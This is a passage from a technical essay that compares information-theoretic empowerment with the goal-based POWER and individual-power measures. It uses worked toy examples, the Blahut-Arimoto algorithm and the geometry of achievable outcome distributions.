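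Noise makes the second term, $H(S\mid A)$, positive. On the worn device, where one press in ten has the effect of the other button, $H(S)$ is 1 bit and $H(S\mid A)$ is 0.469 bits, so one-step empowerment is 0.531 bits, the capacity of that channel. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of outcomes an agent can induce, so the two worn buttons give the agent $2^{0.531}$, or about 1.44, effective outcomes.

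Randomness that the agent cannot influence does not increase empowerment. If a second lamp beside the first flickers at random between on and off, the final reading has an extra bit of uncertainty. Knowing the actions doesn't remove that uncertainty, so both terms rise by 1 bit and their difference stays the same.

Empowerment falls when randomness interferes with what the agent is doing. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* gives an example in which an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't predict accurately. Agents that maximise empowerment therefore avoid colliding, although they aren't explicitly programmed to.

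### Why take the maximum?

Assuming that the agent picks every action equally often makes the mutual information easier to calculate, but can understate how much choice the agent has. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses uniformly, it almost always ends in the first state, and the mutual information is only 0.056 nats, which they give as roughly 0.05. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) But the agent can choose either state, and if it uses the hundredth action half the time, the mutual information is $\ln 2$ nats, which is about 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit.

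The uniform figure depends on how we count actions. If the agent gained another 900 buttons that all did the same thing as the first 99, the figure would fall even lower, although the agent could still do everything it could before and capacity would remain 1 bit.

The same thing happens with long sequences of actions in another example from Jung and colleagues. An agent has two actions with different outcomes, but many longer sequences lead into a state it can't escape. If the agent chooses uniformly among the sequences, the effective number of outcomes falls from 2 over one step to 1.45 over three steps and 1.14 over five. At capacity it stays at 2, because the maximizing distribution gives little or no weight to the redundant sequences.

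Taking the maximum also separates what the agent could do from what it does. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining that the agent's controller has been removed and only the empty shell is being studied. An agent that uses empowerment to decide where to go doesn't have to behave in the random way that achieves the maximum. It can calculate the empowerment of each neighbouring state and move to the one with the most. Some researchers drop the maximum and measure how much a particular agent's actual behaviour influences what it observes. Hadi reports that Abel mostly studies this quantity, called actual empowerment. It is not a capacity, so it is zero for an agent that always presses the same button.

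### How to compute it

In a world without noise, a program only has to list the reachable outcomes and count them. With noise it has to search for the best way of choosing actions, and the usual method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972. Salge and colleagues and Jung and colleagues both use it. In bits, it works as follows:

1. Give every action sequence $a$ the same probability $p(a)$, and work out how likely each outcome $s$ then is overall.
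2. For each sequence, calculate how far its own outcomes differ from the overall mixture: $d_a=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $2^{d_a}$, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Recalculate the mixture and the $d_a$. The current estimate of capacity is $\sum_a p(a)\,d_a$. Go back to step 3 until the estimate stops changing.

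A sequence becomes more likely if its results differ greatly from the mixture, and less likely if they are close to it. Every sequence must start with a probability above zero, because multiplication can't raise a probability of zero.

For example, a device's left button always turns a lamp red, while its right button turns it amber half the time and red otherwise. If both buttons are equally likely to be pressed, the lamp turns red three times in four. Then $d$ is 0.415 for left and 0.208 for right, and the first estimate of capacity is 0.311 bits. After one round of updating, the probability of left rises to 0.536 and the estimate to 0.317 bits. The process converges to a probability of 0.6 for left and a capacity of 0.322 bits. At that point $d$ is 0.322 for both buttons, so changing their probabilities can't increase the estimate further. The unreliable right button is used less often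 than the left, but it is still used because the lamp would otherwise always be red.

Empowerment is difficult to compute because there are so many possible action sequences. With $N$ actions there are $N^n$ sequences of length $n$, and in the version by Jung and colleagues the computation per round grows with the square of that number. For an agent with five actions, going from five steps to ten raises the number of sequences from 3,125 to almost 9.8 million and multiplies the computation per round by nearly ten million.

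Researchers have found several shortcuts. Salge and colleagues describe one by Anthony and others, which keeps only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and then extends them from their end points. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) uses a sparse sample of sequences instead of the full list for worlds without noise. This is much faster, but it makes the agent's decisions partly random.

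### Choosing the sensors and the horizon

The formula contains no goals, but someone still has to decide which differences between outcomes count. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The two actions are the same if the sensor records only the page number, but different if it also records which hand moved. Klyubin and colleagues chose to count only differences the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect.

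They tested the sensor's effect by putting a box on the unlimited grid and calculating five-step empowerment at every cell. The table below gives the range in bits.

| | The agent senses the box | The agent does not sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| The box is fixed | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.86 to 5.93 |
| The agent can push the box | 5.93 to 7.79 | 5.93 everywhere |

A fixed box blocks some of the agent's moves, so empowerment is slightly lower next to it, whether or not the agent can sense it. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment is higher near the box, because the agent can bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, the box doesn't affect empowerment, even though the agent can change the world in the same ways as when it can sense the box.

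The horizon $n$ matters just as much. POWER reduces the weight of later steps gradually, through the discount rate, while endpoint empowerment depends only on the state at step $n$. An agent in a small cell with walls just beyond the neighbouring squares has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field, but far less ten-step empowerment. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that the cells with high ten-step empowerment were roughly those with a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so a local calculation gave a fair idea of a global property. Salge and colleagues point out that this can't hold in general, because the world may be completely different just beyond the horizon, and nobody has worked out when it does hold.

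A longer horizon isn't always better. Given enough steps, an agent can reach all 100 cells of the maze from anywhere, so every cell has an empowerment of $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and the measure no longer ranks them. Too much sensing has a similar effect. If the agent's sensors record every action it has taken, every sequence leads to a different reading and empowerment is again the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods who had to send limited versions of themselves into the Trojan War to find anything worth doing.

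Continuous worlds need a limit on sensing too. On a plane without noise, almost any two action sequences end in slightly different places, and infinitely fine sensors could tell them apart. Jung and colleagues prevent this by adding a little random noise, which in effect sets how small a difference the agent can notice.

These choices weaken the claim that the measure is universal. The same formula applies to a bacterium and a person, but two researchers who choose different sensors or horizons can rank the same situations differently. Still, specifying a sensor is usually easier than specifying a distribution over all the goals an agent might have, particularly for a robot that already has sensors.

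### Letting the agent react

The formula above assumes that the agent chooses all $n$ actions in advance and doesn't adjust them based on what it observes along the way. This is called open-loop empowerment. Closed-loop versions of the measure let each action depend on what the agent has observed so far, which is closer to how real agents act.

Feedback can determine whether an agent controls an outcome. Suppose a device needs two presses, the second of which turns a lamp red or green. After the first press, a warning light briefly shows whether the wires are crossed, which happens at random half the time. An agent that has to choose both presses in advance gets each colour half the time whatever it chooses, so its open-loop empowerment over the lamp's colour is zero. An agent that can look at the light before choosing the second press can produce whichever colour it wants.

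Salge and colleagues report that Capdepuy proposed to calculate closed-loop empowerment with directed information, a quantity for channels with feedback. If $A_t$ is the action just before the reading $S_t$, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_1,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far add to a prediction of the next reading, given the earlier readings. The sum measures influence on the whole series of readings, not just the last one. For the device with the warning light, the sum's maximum is 1 bit, as it should be.

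In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) describes a scenario where it matters a lot. A robot stands on the left of a grid. A narrow bridge, three steps long and with deadly water on both sides, leads to a large open area on the right. At each step, the wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the robot to a random neighbouring square. Open-loop empowerment falls as the robot approaches the middle of the bridge, because many fixed sequences of actions end in the water. A robot that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest open-loop empowerment would therefore stay on the left and never find the open area.

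Tiomkin and colleagues propose process empowerment instead:

$$\mathfrak E^{\text{PR}}_n(s)=\max_{\pi}\ I(S_n;\,S_1,\dots,S_{n-1},A_1,\dots,A_n\mid s),$$

where $\pi$ now stands for rules that choose each action in the light of earlier readings and actions. They compute it with an extended Blahut-Arimoto algorithm that updates a separate rule for each step. On the windy bridge, process empowerment rises steadily from left to right, so the robot has a reason to cross. Without wind it is equal to open-loop empowerment, because an agent that knows its own actions can already predict everything it will observe.

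But process empowerment also counts some randomness that the agent can't control. Imagine a lamp that turns red or green at random on the first step and then keeps its colour, whatever anyone does. The first reading predicts the last one perfectly, so process empowerment over two steps is 1 bit, even though the agent has no influence. Directed information is zero here, because the actions add nothing to the prediction. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise. They suggest that leaving the observed states out of the logarithm could isolate the agent's own effect, but they keep the present form because their algorithm can compute it. Part of the increase on the windy bridge may therefore come from the wind itself rather than from the robot's ability to correct its course.

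## In which cases do the two measures disagree when nothing is left to chance?

Empowerment and POWER can disagree even in a world without chance, where calculating empowerment only means counting distinguishable outcomes. In an appendix to their paper, Turner and colleagues present three small worlds of this kind and argue that endpoint empowerment, which depends only on the state after $n$ steps, gives counterintuitive answers about them. They draw the worlds as diagrams and don't calculate POWER for them. The numbers below come from applying the definitions, with IID rewards, to the smallest worlds that have the same structure.

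### A hub with two spokes

An agent starts at a hub. It must step to the left spoke or the right spoke, and from either spoke it must step back to the hub. After an odd number of steps, the agent is at whichever spoke it last chose, so its endpoint empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number of steps, it is back at the hub whatever it did, so its endpoint empowerment is 0. The values alternate between 1 and 0 as the horizon grows, so they do not converge.

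At every even horizon, the hub has the same empowerment as a dead end, even though an agent at the hub will keep making choices and an agent in a dead end never will. A spoke has the opposite pattern, with 0 bits at odd horizons and 1 bit at even ones. An agent that values states by their empowerment would therefore prefer the hub if its designer sets $n$ to 5 and a spoke if its designer sets $n$ to 6.

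POWER does not have this problem. For each goal, an agent starting at the hub gets the better spoke's reward on odd steps and the hub's reward on even steps. This gives the same formula as for the home state with its round trip, so the hub's POWER also tends to 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient. A spoke's POWER is slightly lower, because the agent has to wait a step before it can choose, but it has the same limit.

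### Is a horizon more arbitrary than a discount rate?

Turner and colleagues also object that the horizon is arbitrary and doesn't account for the agent's discount rate. Researchers pick the horizon by hand. Tiomkin and colleagues, for example, simulated an agent that had to get past a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in a hallway, and chose a horizon of 3 for all their runs. But calculating POWER also requires a discount rate. If engineers trained an agent with a known discount rate, we can use that rate. We can't look up a person's discount rate, so we have to choose one to calculate their POWER.

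The choice of discount rate $\gamma$ can change which state has more POWER. Suppose one visitor can spend the next step in any of three museums and must then stay in a waiting room forever. Another visitor must wait for one step and can then choose one of two houses to live in forever. The first visitor's state has a POWER of $\tfrac34(1-\gamma)+\tfrac12\gamma$, and the second's has $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)+\tfrac23\gamma$, so the first is higher when $\gamma<0.6$ and the second is higher when $\gamma>0.6$.

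| | Three museums for one step | Two houses for ever, after a wait |
|---|---|---|
| POWER at a discount rate of 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.583 |
| POWER at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| POWER at 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| Endpoint empowerment, one step | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Endpoint empowerment, two or more steps | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both measures rank the museums first for a short outlook and the houses first for a long one, so the ranking by POWER depends on the chosen discount rate, just as the ranking by empowerment depends on the chosen horizon. Near a discount rate of 0.6, the two visitors have almost the same POWER, so a small error in the rate does little harm. Changing the horizon by one step, however, takes the visitor with the museums from 1.58 bits ahead in empowerment to 1 bit behind.

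POWER changes smoothly because it takes a weighted average over all future steps. The next step has a weight of $1-\gamma$, the one after that $(1-\gamma)\gamma$, and so on. Averaging endpoint empowerment over horizons with the same weights removes the problem with odd and even horizons. The hub then gets $1/(1+\gamma)$ bits, which tends to half a bit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The museums and the houses tie at a discount rate of 0.613, close to the 0.6 at which they tie under POWER. The hub is therefore a reason not to measure an agent's power at a single future step, but it doesn't show that a measure of power needs goals.

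Long horizons also make endpoint empowerment equal in every cell of the 100-cell maze, but they have the same effect on POWER. If the agent can stay in any cell, its POWER tends to 100/101 in every cell as the discount rate approaches 1. This seems right, because the starting cell shouldn't matter to an agent that can get anywhere and has unlimited patience.

### Linked and separate choices

The other two worlds are a stronger argument against endpoint empowerment. In both, a traveller spends one step on either the coast road or the mountain road, then settles permanently in the north town or the south town. In one world, the coast road leads only to the north town and the mountain road only to the south town. In the other, the roads meet at a junction, so the traveller can reach either town from either road.

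Endpoint empowerment is 1 bit in both versions at every horizon, because the traveller can be on either of two roads after one step and in either of two towns after any larger number of steps. Averaging over horizons therefore doesn't distinguish the two versions. But a traveller who wants to see the coast and live in the south can do both only if the choices are separate. Turner and colleagues use a goal of this kind to explain what endpoint empowerment misses. At a discount rate of 1/2, with a reward of 1 for the coast road and the south town and 0 for everything else, the normalised optimal value is 1 with separate choices and 1/2 with linked ones.

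Now average over all goals at the same discount rate. The road and the town each have a weight of 1/2. With separate choices, the traveller gets the better of two roads and the better of two towns, so POWER is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac{40}{60}.$$

With linked choices, the traveller has two complete journeys to choose from, and each is worth the average of two random rewards. The chance that such an average is below $x$ is $F(x)=2x^2$ for $x$ up to 1/2 and $F(x)=1-2(1-x)^2$ above that. The better of the two journeys is therefore worth, on average,

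$$1-\int_0^1F(x)^2\,dx=1-\tfrac{23}{60}=\tfrac{37}{60}.$$

Linking the choices lowers the traveller's POWER by 0.05. Separate choices give strictly more POWER under IID rewards, uniform or not, at every discount rate between 0 and 1, because the options with separate choices contain a copy of the options with linked ones. For reward distributions that are not IID, Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result. Across all the ways of swapping which states get which rewards in a bounded distribution, separate choices give more POWER in at least as many cases as linked choices do. There can still be exceptions, such as a set of goals that only the world with linked choices can satisfy.

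The difference in POWER shrinks as the traveller becomes more patient, because the road lasts for only one step. It is 0.016 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 0.002 at 0.99. As the discount rate approaches 1, the POWER of both versions approaches 2/3, so in the limit POWER doesn't distinguish them either.

Endpoint empowerment is also 1 bit at every horizon for both the home state with its round trip and the free pair of rooms, even though their POWER differs. The agent at home can't spend two steps in a row away, but endpoint empowerment doesn't reflect this because it considers only one time step at a time.

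These objections apply to the form of empowerment that many researchers use. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), which proposes a motivation based on whole paths of actions and states, defines empowerment for comparison as the channel capacity between $n$ actions and the resulting state. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), which uses empowerment to plan a controlled system's movements, also calculates it from the final state. The objections also apply to process empowerment, which lets the agent react to what it observes, because it equals ordinary empowerment when nothing is left to chance.

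### Measuring capacity to the whole history

Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment can be adjusted to handle their cases, perhaps by measuring capacity to the whole sequence of states instead of the last one. This measure is called trajectory empowerment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt a form of it that allows feedback. They point out that it is never lower than the endpoint form, since the sequence includes the final state. Because it is a total over all the steps, values are comparable only when they cover the same number of steps.

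Without chance, trajectory empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of state sequences that the agent can produce. The traveller can make two journeys when the choices are linked (1 bit) and four when they are separate (2 bits). Over three steps, the agent with the free pair of rooms can produce all eight sequences of rooms, or 3 bits. The agent at home can produce only the five in which it is never away twice in a row, which gives $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Trajectory empowerment therefore distinguishes the states in both pairs, which endpoint empowerment could not, and ranks the states within each pair as POWER does.

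The hub's trajectory empowerment over one, two, three and four steps is 1, 1, 2 and 2 bits. The total grows without limit as the number of steps increases, but the average per step approaches half a bit.

Turner and colleagues suggest a narrower version, which counts only the trajectories that stationary policies produce. A stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. At the hub, an agent following one can visit the left spoke every time or the right spoke every time, but it can't alternate between them. It has two possible trajectories, or 1 bit, at every horizon, so there is no need to divide by the number of steps. The table compares the versions over three steps and adds a state from which the agent makes one permanent choice among three places.

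| Starting position | Endpoint empowerment | Trajectory empowerment | The same, stationary policies only | POWER at a discount rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with two spokes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.611 |
| Home with a round trip | 1 | 2.32 | 1 | 0.611 |
| Free pair of rooms | 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.667 |
| Linked choices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.617 |
| Separate choices | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.667 |
| One permanent choice among three | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.75 |

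Turner repeats the comparison in his 2022 dissertation and says only that his way of quantifying power "seems better" than empowerment. This caution fits the evidence, because the three worlds show a fault in endpoint empowerment, and his own paper suggests how to repair it.

### What the repair costs

In the last row of the table, trajectory empowerment disagrees with POWER from two steps onwards. An agent that moves freely between two rooms has $n$ bits of trajectory empowerment over $n$ steps, while an agent that makes one permanent choice among three places has $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, for any number of steps. The pair of rooms therefore scores higher except over a single step. But the permanent choice has more POWER at every discount rate, 3/4 against 2/3. Endpoint empowerment agrees with POWER here, so the disagreement comes from measuring whole trajectories.

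The two measures can disagree widely. A permanent choice among 1,024 places gives an agent 10 bits of trajectory empowerment and a POWER of 0.999. An agent that can only walk back and forth between two rooms exceeds those 10 bits after eleven steps.

Dividing by the number of steps makes this worse. As the number of steps grows, any one-off choice, whether among three places or a million, tends to 0 bits per step, the same as a dead end. Linked and separate choices also both tend to zero, so the division gives the hub a limit but removes the distinction between the two kinds of journey.

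Trajectory empowerment can also differ between states that have equal POWER. The hub and the home state have the same POWER at every discount rate, but the number of sequences grows faster from the home state (2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on). In the long run, the growth comes to about 0.69 bits per step from the home state, compared with 0.5 from the hub.

The repair also undoes one of the best-known results about empowerment. On the unlimited grid that Klyubin and colleagues studied, an agent that could push and sense the box had more endpoint empowerment near it, which fits the intuition that a movable object within reach is useful. With trajectory empowerment, the box makes no difference. The agent's five actions always lead to five different cells, even when it pushes the box, so every action can be identified from the sequence of cells. All 3,125 sequences of five actions therefore count as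 different, and trajectory empowerment is 11.6 bits everywhere on the grid. This equals the upper limit that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give for trajectory empowerment, which is $n$ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

Salge and colleagues noticed this danger in an earlier measure, similar to trajectory empowerment, that Klyubin and colleagues call interleaved empowerment. Its outcome includes sensor readings from before some of the actions. Salge and colleagues comment that such a measure partly captures how rich the action sequences are, as well as how the world responds.

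Restricting the count to stationary policies reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. The agent with two rooms then has three trajectories: it can stay, cross and stay there, or alternate for ever. This ties it with an agent that makes a permanent choice among three places, although the latter still has higher POWER. The tie depends on counting alternation as a separate option, even though it is dominated. With more rooms, the two measures can again rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that moves freely among three rooms has eleven stationary trajectories, one more than an agent with a permanent choice among ten places, but its POWER is lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.91.

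### Goals about states and goals about histories

How useful it is to walk back and forth depends on what the agent might want. Suppose the two rooms are the on and off positions of a lamp that a prisoner can switch at every step. The prisoner can send $n$ bits in $n$ steps to a friend watching from across the street. Another prisoner, who can set a lamp only once, to one of three colours, can send only 1.58 bits. The first lamp is much more useful for communicating with the friend, as its higher trajectory empowerment indicates.

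The first prisoner's POWER does not include this use. Each goal in the average assigns rewards to the two states "on" and "off", so it is best to put the lamp in the better position and leave it there. No reward function over those two states can express the goal of sending a particular message, because that goal concerns the order of events. Many ordinary goals are like this, including Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples of eating an apple after finishing one's coffee and never entering a certain room.

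They also show how to turn goals about histories into goals about states, by letting each state record everything that led up to it. The lamp then no longer has two states. It has a branching tree of them, with "on, then off" and "off, then off" in different places. Suppose that the world stops after $n$ steps, that each complete history has its own random reward, and that the agent is fully patient, so that only the final reward matters. If the agent can produce $N$ different histories, its POWER is the average value of the largest of $N$ random numbers:

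$$\text{POWER}=\frac{N}{N+1},\qquad N=2^{\text{trajectory empowerment}}.$$

POWER now ranks states in the same order as trajectory empowerment. Over one step, the lamp that can be switched scores 2/3 and the permanent choice among three colours scores 3/4. Over two steps, the switchable lamp scores 4/5 and overtakes the permanent choice, just as it does in bits. Heitzig and Potham's individual power also gives the same order if every complete history is a goal and delay doesn't count, since it is then $\log_2 N$ bits.

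The same argument explains how endpoint empowerment ranks states. If goals concern only the state at step $n$, and the agent can reach $k$ states by then, the best one is worth $k/(k+1)$ on average, which increases with $k$, as $\log_2 k$ does. Linked and separate choices tie under such goals because no goal depends on both the road and the town. So when nothing is left to chance, both forms of empowerment rank states by how well an agent could achieve a range of goals, just as POWER does. The goals concern a single step for endpoint empowerment and the whole history for trajectory empowerment, where any two histories can differ in value, however similar they are. POWER lies between these because its goals cover every step, but a state has the same reward whenever the agent visits it, apart from discounting.

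Turner and colleagues also chose POWER because they think its definition, which uses optimal value, is better suited to MDPs. This is true in the sense that rewards in their MDPs belong to states, so POWER ignores differences between histories that no reward can reflect. But the modeller decides what the states record, and that decision can change which option has more POWER even when the options themselves stay the same. In the prisoner's case, POWER is higher for the permanent choice of colour if the states record only the lamp's present position, but higher for the lamp that can be switched, from the second step on, if they also record its past positions.

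## How are the two measures related when actions have uncertain results?

When an action can have several results, counting outcomes is not enough to measure control. Suppose one diner can order soup or curry and always gets what they ordered. Another chooses between two menus, and the kitchen tosses a coin to decide the dish. Menu A brings soup or pasta, and menu B brings curry or pizza. Most people would say the second diner has less control over dinner, because they can't guarantee any particular dish.

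Both diners have the same empowerment. The ordinary diner's plate shows which dish they ordered, and the other diner's plate shows which menu they chose. In both cases, the result removes all uncertainty about the action, so the capacity is 1 bit. The coin makes the other diner's dish less predictable, but the dish still shows which menu they chose.

The goal-based measures do differ between the two diners, as they did in the earlier comparison of two certain outcomes with two coin tosses. POWER is 2/3 for the ordinary diner and 37/60, or 0.617, for the other. Individual power with $\zeta=2$ is 1 bit for the ordinary diner and 0 for the other. In all the examples in this section, the agent chooses once and the outcome is permanent, so POWER doesn't depend on the discount rate. The traveller with linked choices also had a POWER of 37/60, because that traveller also chose between two averages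 of two random rewards.

The tie is sometimes right. If everyone liked soup and pasta equally, and curry and pizza equally, the coin tosses wouldn't matter, and both diners would have a POWER of 2/3. This can't happen with IID rewards, because they make two dishes on the same menu differ in value as much as any other two.

### Two devices that the measures rank in opposite orders

The measures can also disagree about which of two devices gives its user more power. Device X has one button that always gives outcome 1 and another that gives outcome 1 or 2 with equal probability. Device Y has a button for each outcome, which gives that outcome 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent.

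| | Device X | Device Y |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.322 bits | 0.278 bits |
| POWER | 0.583 | 0.600 |
| Individual power, $\zeta=1$ | 0.585 bits | 0.678 bits |
| Individual power, $\zeta=2$ | 0.322 bits | 0.356 bits |

Device X works like the lamp with an unreliable right button, so its capacity is also the 0.322 bits found with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Device Y has a capacity of 1 bit minus the 0.722-bit entropy of an 80–20 chance, or 0.278 bits.

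With two outcomes, POWER depends on only one number. Let $w$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest chance of outcome 1 that the buttons offer. An agent that pressed one of the two buttons at random would get 1/2 on average. By pressing the better button for its goal, it gains $w/2$ times the difference between the two rewards, and two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average. So

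$$\text{POWER}=\tfrac12+\tfrac{w}{6}.$$

On device X, the chance of outcome 1 is 1 or 0.5, depending on the action, so $w$ is 0.5. On device Y, it is 0.8 or 0.2, so $w$ is 0.6.

Individual power is calculated from the chance of getting each outcome when the user wants it. These chances are 1 and 0.5 on device X, and 0.8 for both outcomes on device Y. If both goals are equally likely, the user succeeds 75 per cent of the time with X and 80 per cent of the time with Y.

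Device X nevertheless has more empowerment because some of its results are conclusive. If the user presses both buttons equally often, a quarter of the presses on device X give outcome 2. Only the coin button can produce that outcome, so it removes the observer's full bit of uncertainty about which button was pressed. The other presses give outcome 1, which makes the probability of the sure button two-thirds and removes 0.08 bits. The average over all presses is 0.311 bits, and pressing the sure button more often raises it to 0.322. On device Y no result is conclusive, and every press removes 0.278 bits.

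If both buttons are equally likely, an observer's best guess at which one was pressed is right 75 per cent of the time for device X and 80 per cent for device Y, so easier guessing doesn't explain X's higher empowerment. Mutual information gives extra weight to certainty, which is useful for sending messages. Over thousands of presses, a person using a suitable code can send a friend more on X than on Y, with very few errors. But someone who presses once to get an outcome they want is better off with Y on average.

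Individual power doesn't always agree with POWER here. As $\zeta$ increases, the certain outcome on device X gets more weight, and device X has the higher score when $\zeta$ is above about 2.25. Heitzig and Potham prefer a value of 2, which is not far below that.

### One set, two ways of measuring its size

Both measures can be understood as the size of the same set, which contains every probability distribution over outcomes that an agent can achieve. Each action gives one distribution, and choosing between actions at random gives mixtures of them. With two outcomes, we can draw this set as an interval of possible probabilities of outcome 1, which runs from 0.5 to 1 for device X and from 0.2 to 0.8 for device Y.

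POWER measures how far the set reaches in the direction of each goal, and averages over goals. Following the definition that Turner and colleagues give, and writing $P$ for the set and $d$ for a distribution in it,

$$\text{POWER}=\mathbb E_R\left[\max_{d\in P}\ \sum_s d(s)R(s)\right].$$

Capacity measures the radius of the set. To find it, choose a central distribution $q$ that keeps the farthest member of the set as close as possible:

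$$C=\min_q\ \max_{d\in P}\ D(d\,\|\,q),\qquad D(d\,\|\,q)=\sum_s d(s)\log_2\frac{d(s)}{q(s)}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm also uses to compare each action's results with the overall mixture. For device X, the central distribution gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.8, and each button's outcome distribution has a divergence of 0.322 bits from it.

The two measures use different scales of distance. With two outcomes, POWER depends on the length of the interval, wherever the interval is. Capacity depends on divergence, which is larger for the same difference in probability when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. If we moved device X's interval to the middle, so that it ran from 0.25 to 0.75, its POWER would still be 0.583, but its capacity would fall from 0.322 to 0.189 bits because there would no longer be a button that rules out one of the outcomes.

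The same picture shows why empowerment was the same for linked and separate choices in the example of the two roads and two towns. At a discount rate of 1/2, the traveller spends half of the discounted time on a road and half in a town. With linked choices, the set of achievable distributions is a line between two journeys. With separate choices, it is a square with four journeys at its corners. The square extends farther towards some goals, which raises POWER. But its corners are as far from its centre as the ends of the line are from the line's centre, so both sets have a radius of 1 bit.

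Ordinary endpoint empowerment doesn't use this set of discounted distributions, because it depends only on the state after $n$ steps. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) changes the definition so that it does. The agent now chooses among whole policies, which can react to what happens, and an observer sees the state at a random time whose distribution depends on the discount rate. Empowerment is then the radius of the set of discounted state distributions that the agent can achieve. POWER uses the same set, except that it leaves out the present state. The new definition also addresses the criticism that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon and doesn't account for the discount rate.

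### Preparing for an unknown goal

The geometric comparison comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In some methods, the agent practises before it has a reward function by learning a set of policies, called skills, that maximise the mutual information between the choice of skill and the states the agent visits. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well this prepares the agent for a goal it learns about later.

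They describe the achievable state distributions as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with corners. For any reward function over states, at least one corner is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward function. They prove that the skills which maximise mutual information are always at corners, so every learned skill is optimal for some reward function. But the skills do not generally reach all the corners, however many the agent learns, so some reward functions may have no optimal skill among those learned.

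A device with three buttons shows how this happens. Button A gives outcome 1 90 per cent of the time and outcome 3 otherwise. Button B gives outcome 2 90 per cent of the time and outcome 3 otherwise. Button C gives outcome 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The device's capacity is 0.9 bits, which the user reaches by pressing only A and B. Button C is 0.74 bits from the centre, closer than A and B, so pressing it would reduce the mutual information.

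For a person who wants outcome 3, button C raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent. Removing the button would leave the device's empowerment at 0.9 bits but lower POWER from 0.671 to 0.650 and individual power with $\zeta=1$ from 1.20 to 0.93 bits.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a result in favour of maximising mutual information. In their setup, an agent starts with a default behaviour, which it can change after an adversary chooses a reward function. Its penalty is the divergence between its new behaviour and its default, plus its regret (the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets). The default that minimises the worst-case penalty is the average behaviour of the skills that maximise mutual information. With that default, the worst-case penalty equals the maximum mutual information.

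The adversary can make the rewards so large that even a small regret outweighs the penalty for changing behaviour. The agent must then move all the way to the best corner, and the worst case is the corner farthest from its default. The safest default is therefore the centre of the set, and the worst-case penalty is the radius. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealised model of learning, since it assumes the agent can make the change exactly and ignores how it would collect the necessary data.

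This relates capacity to goals, but capacity measures a penalty under the worst goal, while POWER measures how well the agent can do on average across goals. The penalty is higher where empowerment is higher, because the behaviours that could turn out to be best differ more from each other. So the theorem describes how an agent can prepare for an unknown goal from its current state, but it doesn't imply that the agent should prefer states with more empowerment.

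Ji and colleagues address that question more directly. They prove that, in a world with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent there can adapt to a random reward function, provided that no direction in the space of rewards is more likely than another. But a lower bound doesn't determine which of two states is better. For any reward distribution that is symmetric between the two outcomes, choosing the right button is worth more on device Y than on X, although X has more empowerment.

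The guarantee can fail if the distribution favours some directions, since an agent in a state with high empowerment may then gain nothing by adapting. It can also fail if states are continuous, because the gain from adapting can then be arbitrarily small however large the empowerment is. For example, an agent that can put a pointer in any of a million distinguishable positions within one millimetre has almost 20 bits of empowerment, but if rewards change smoothly with position, all those positions are worth nearly the same.

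### A ceiling on empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment for a person who makes one choice. They assume that the possible goals are the individual outcomes, that the person always takes the action most likely to achieve their goal, and that $\zeta$ is 1.

The geometric picture gives a short version of the proof that capacity can't be larger than individual power. Individual power is $\log_2 Z$, where $Z$ is the sum, over all outcomes $s$, of the highest probability that any action gives $s$. Dividing each of these highest probabilities by $Z$ gives a distribution $q$ that can serve as the centre. No action gives any outcome $s$ a probability of more than $Z$ times $q(s)$, so no action is farther than $\log_2 Z$ from this centre. Capacity is the radius around the best possible centre, so it is at most $\log_2 Z$.

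For devices with two outcomes, this also gives a lower bound on POWER. The sum $Z$ is then $1+w$, and POWER is $\tfrac12+\tfrac w6$, so

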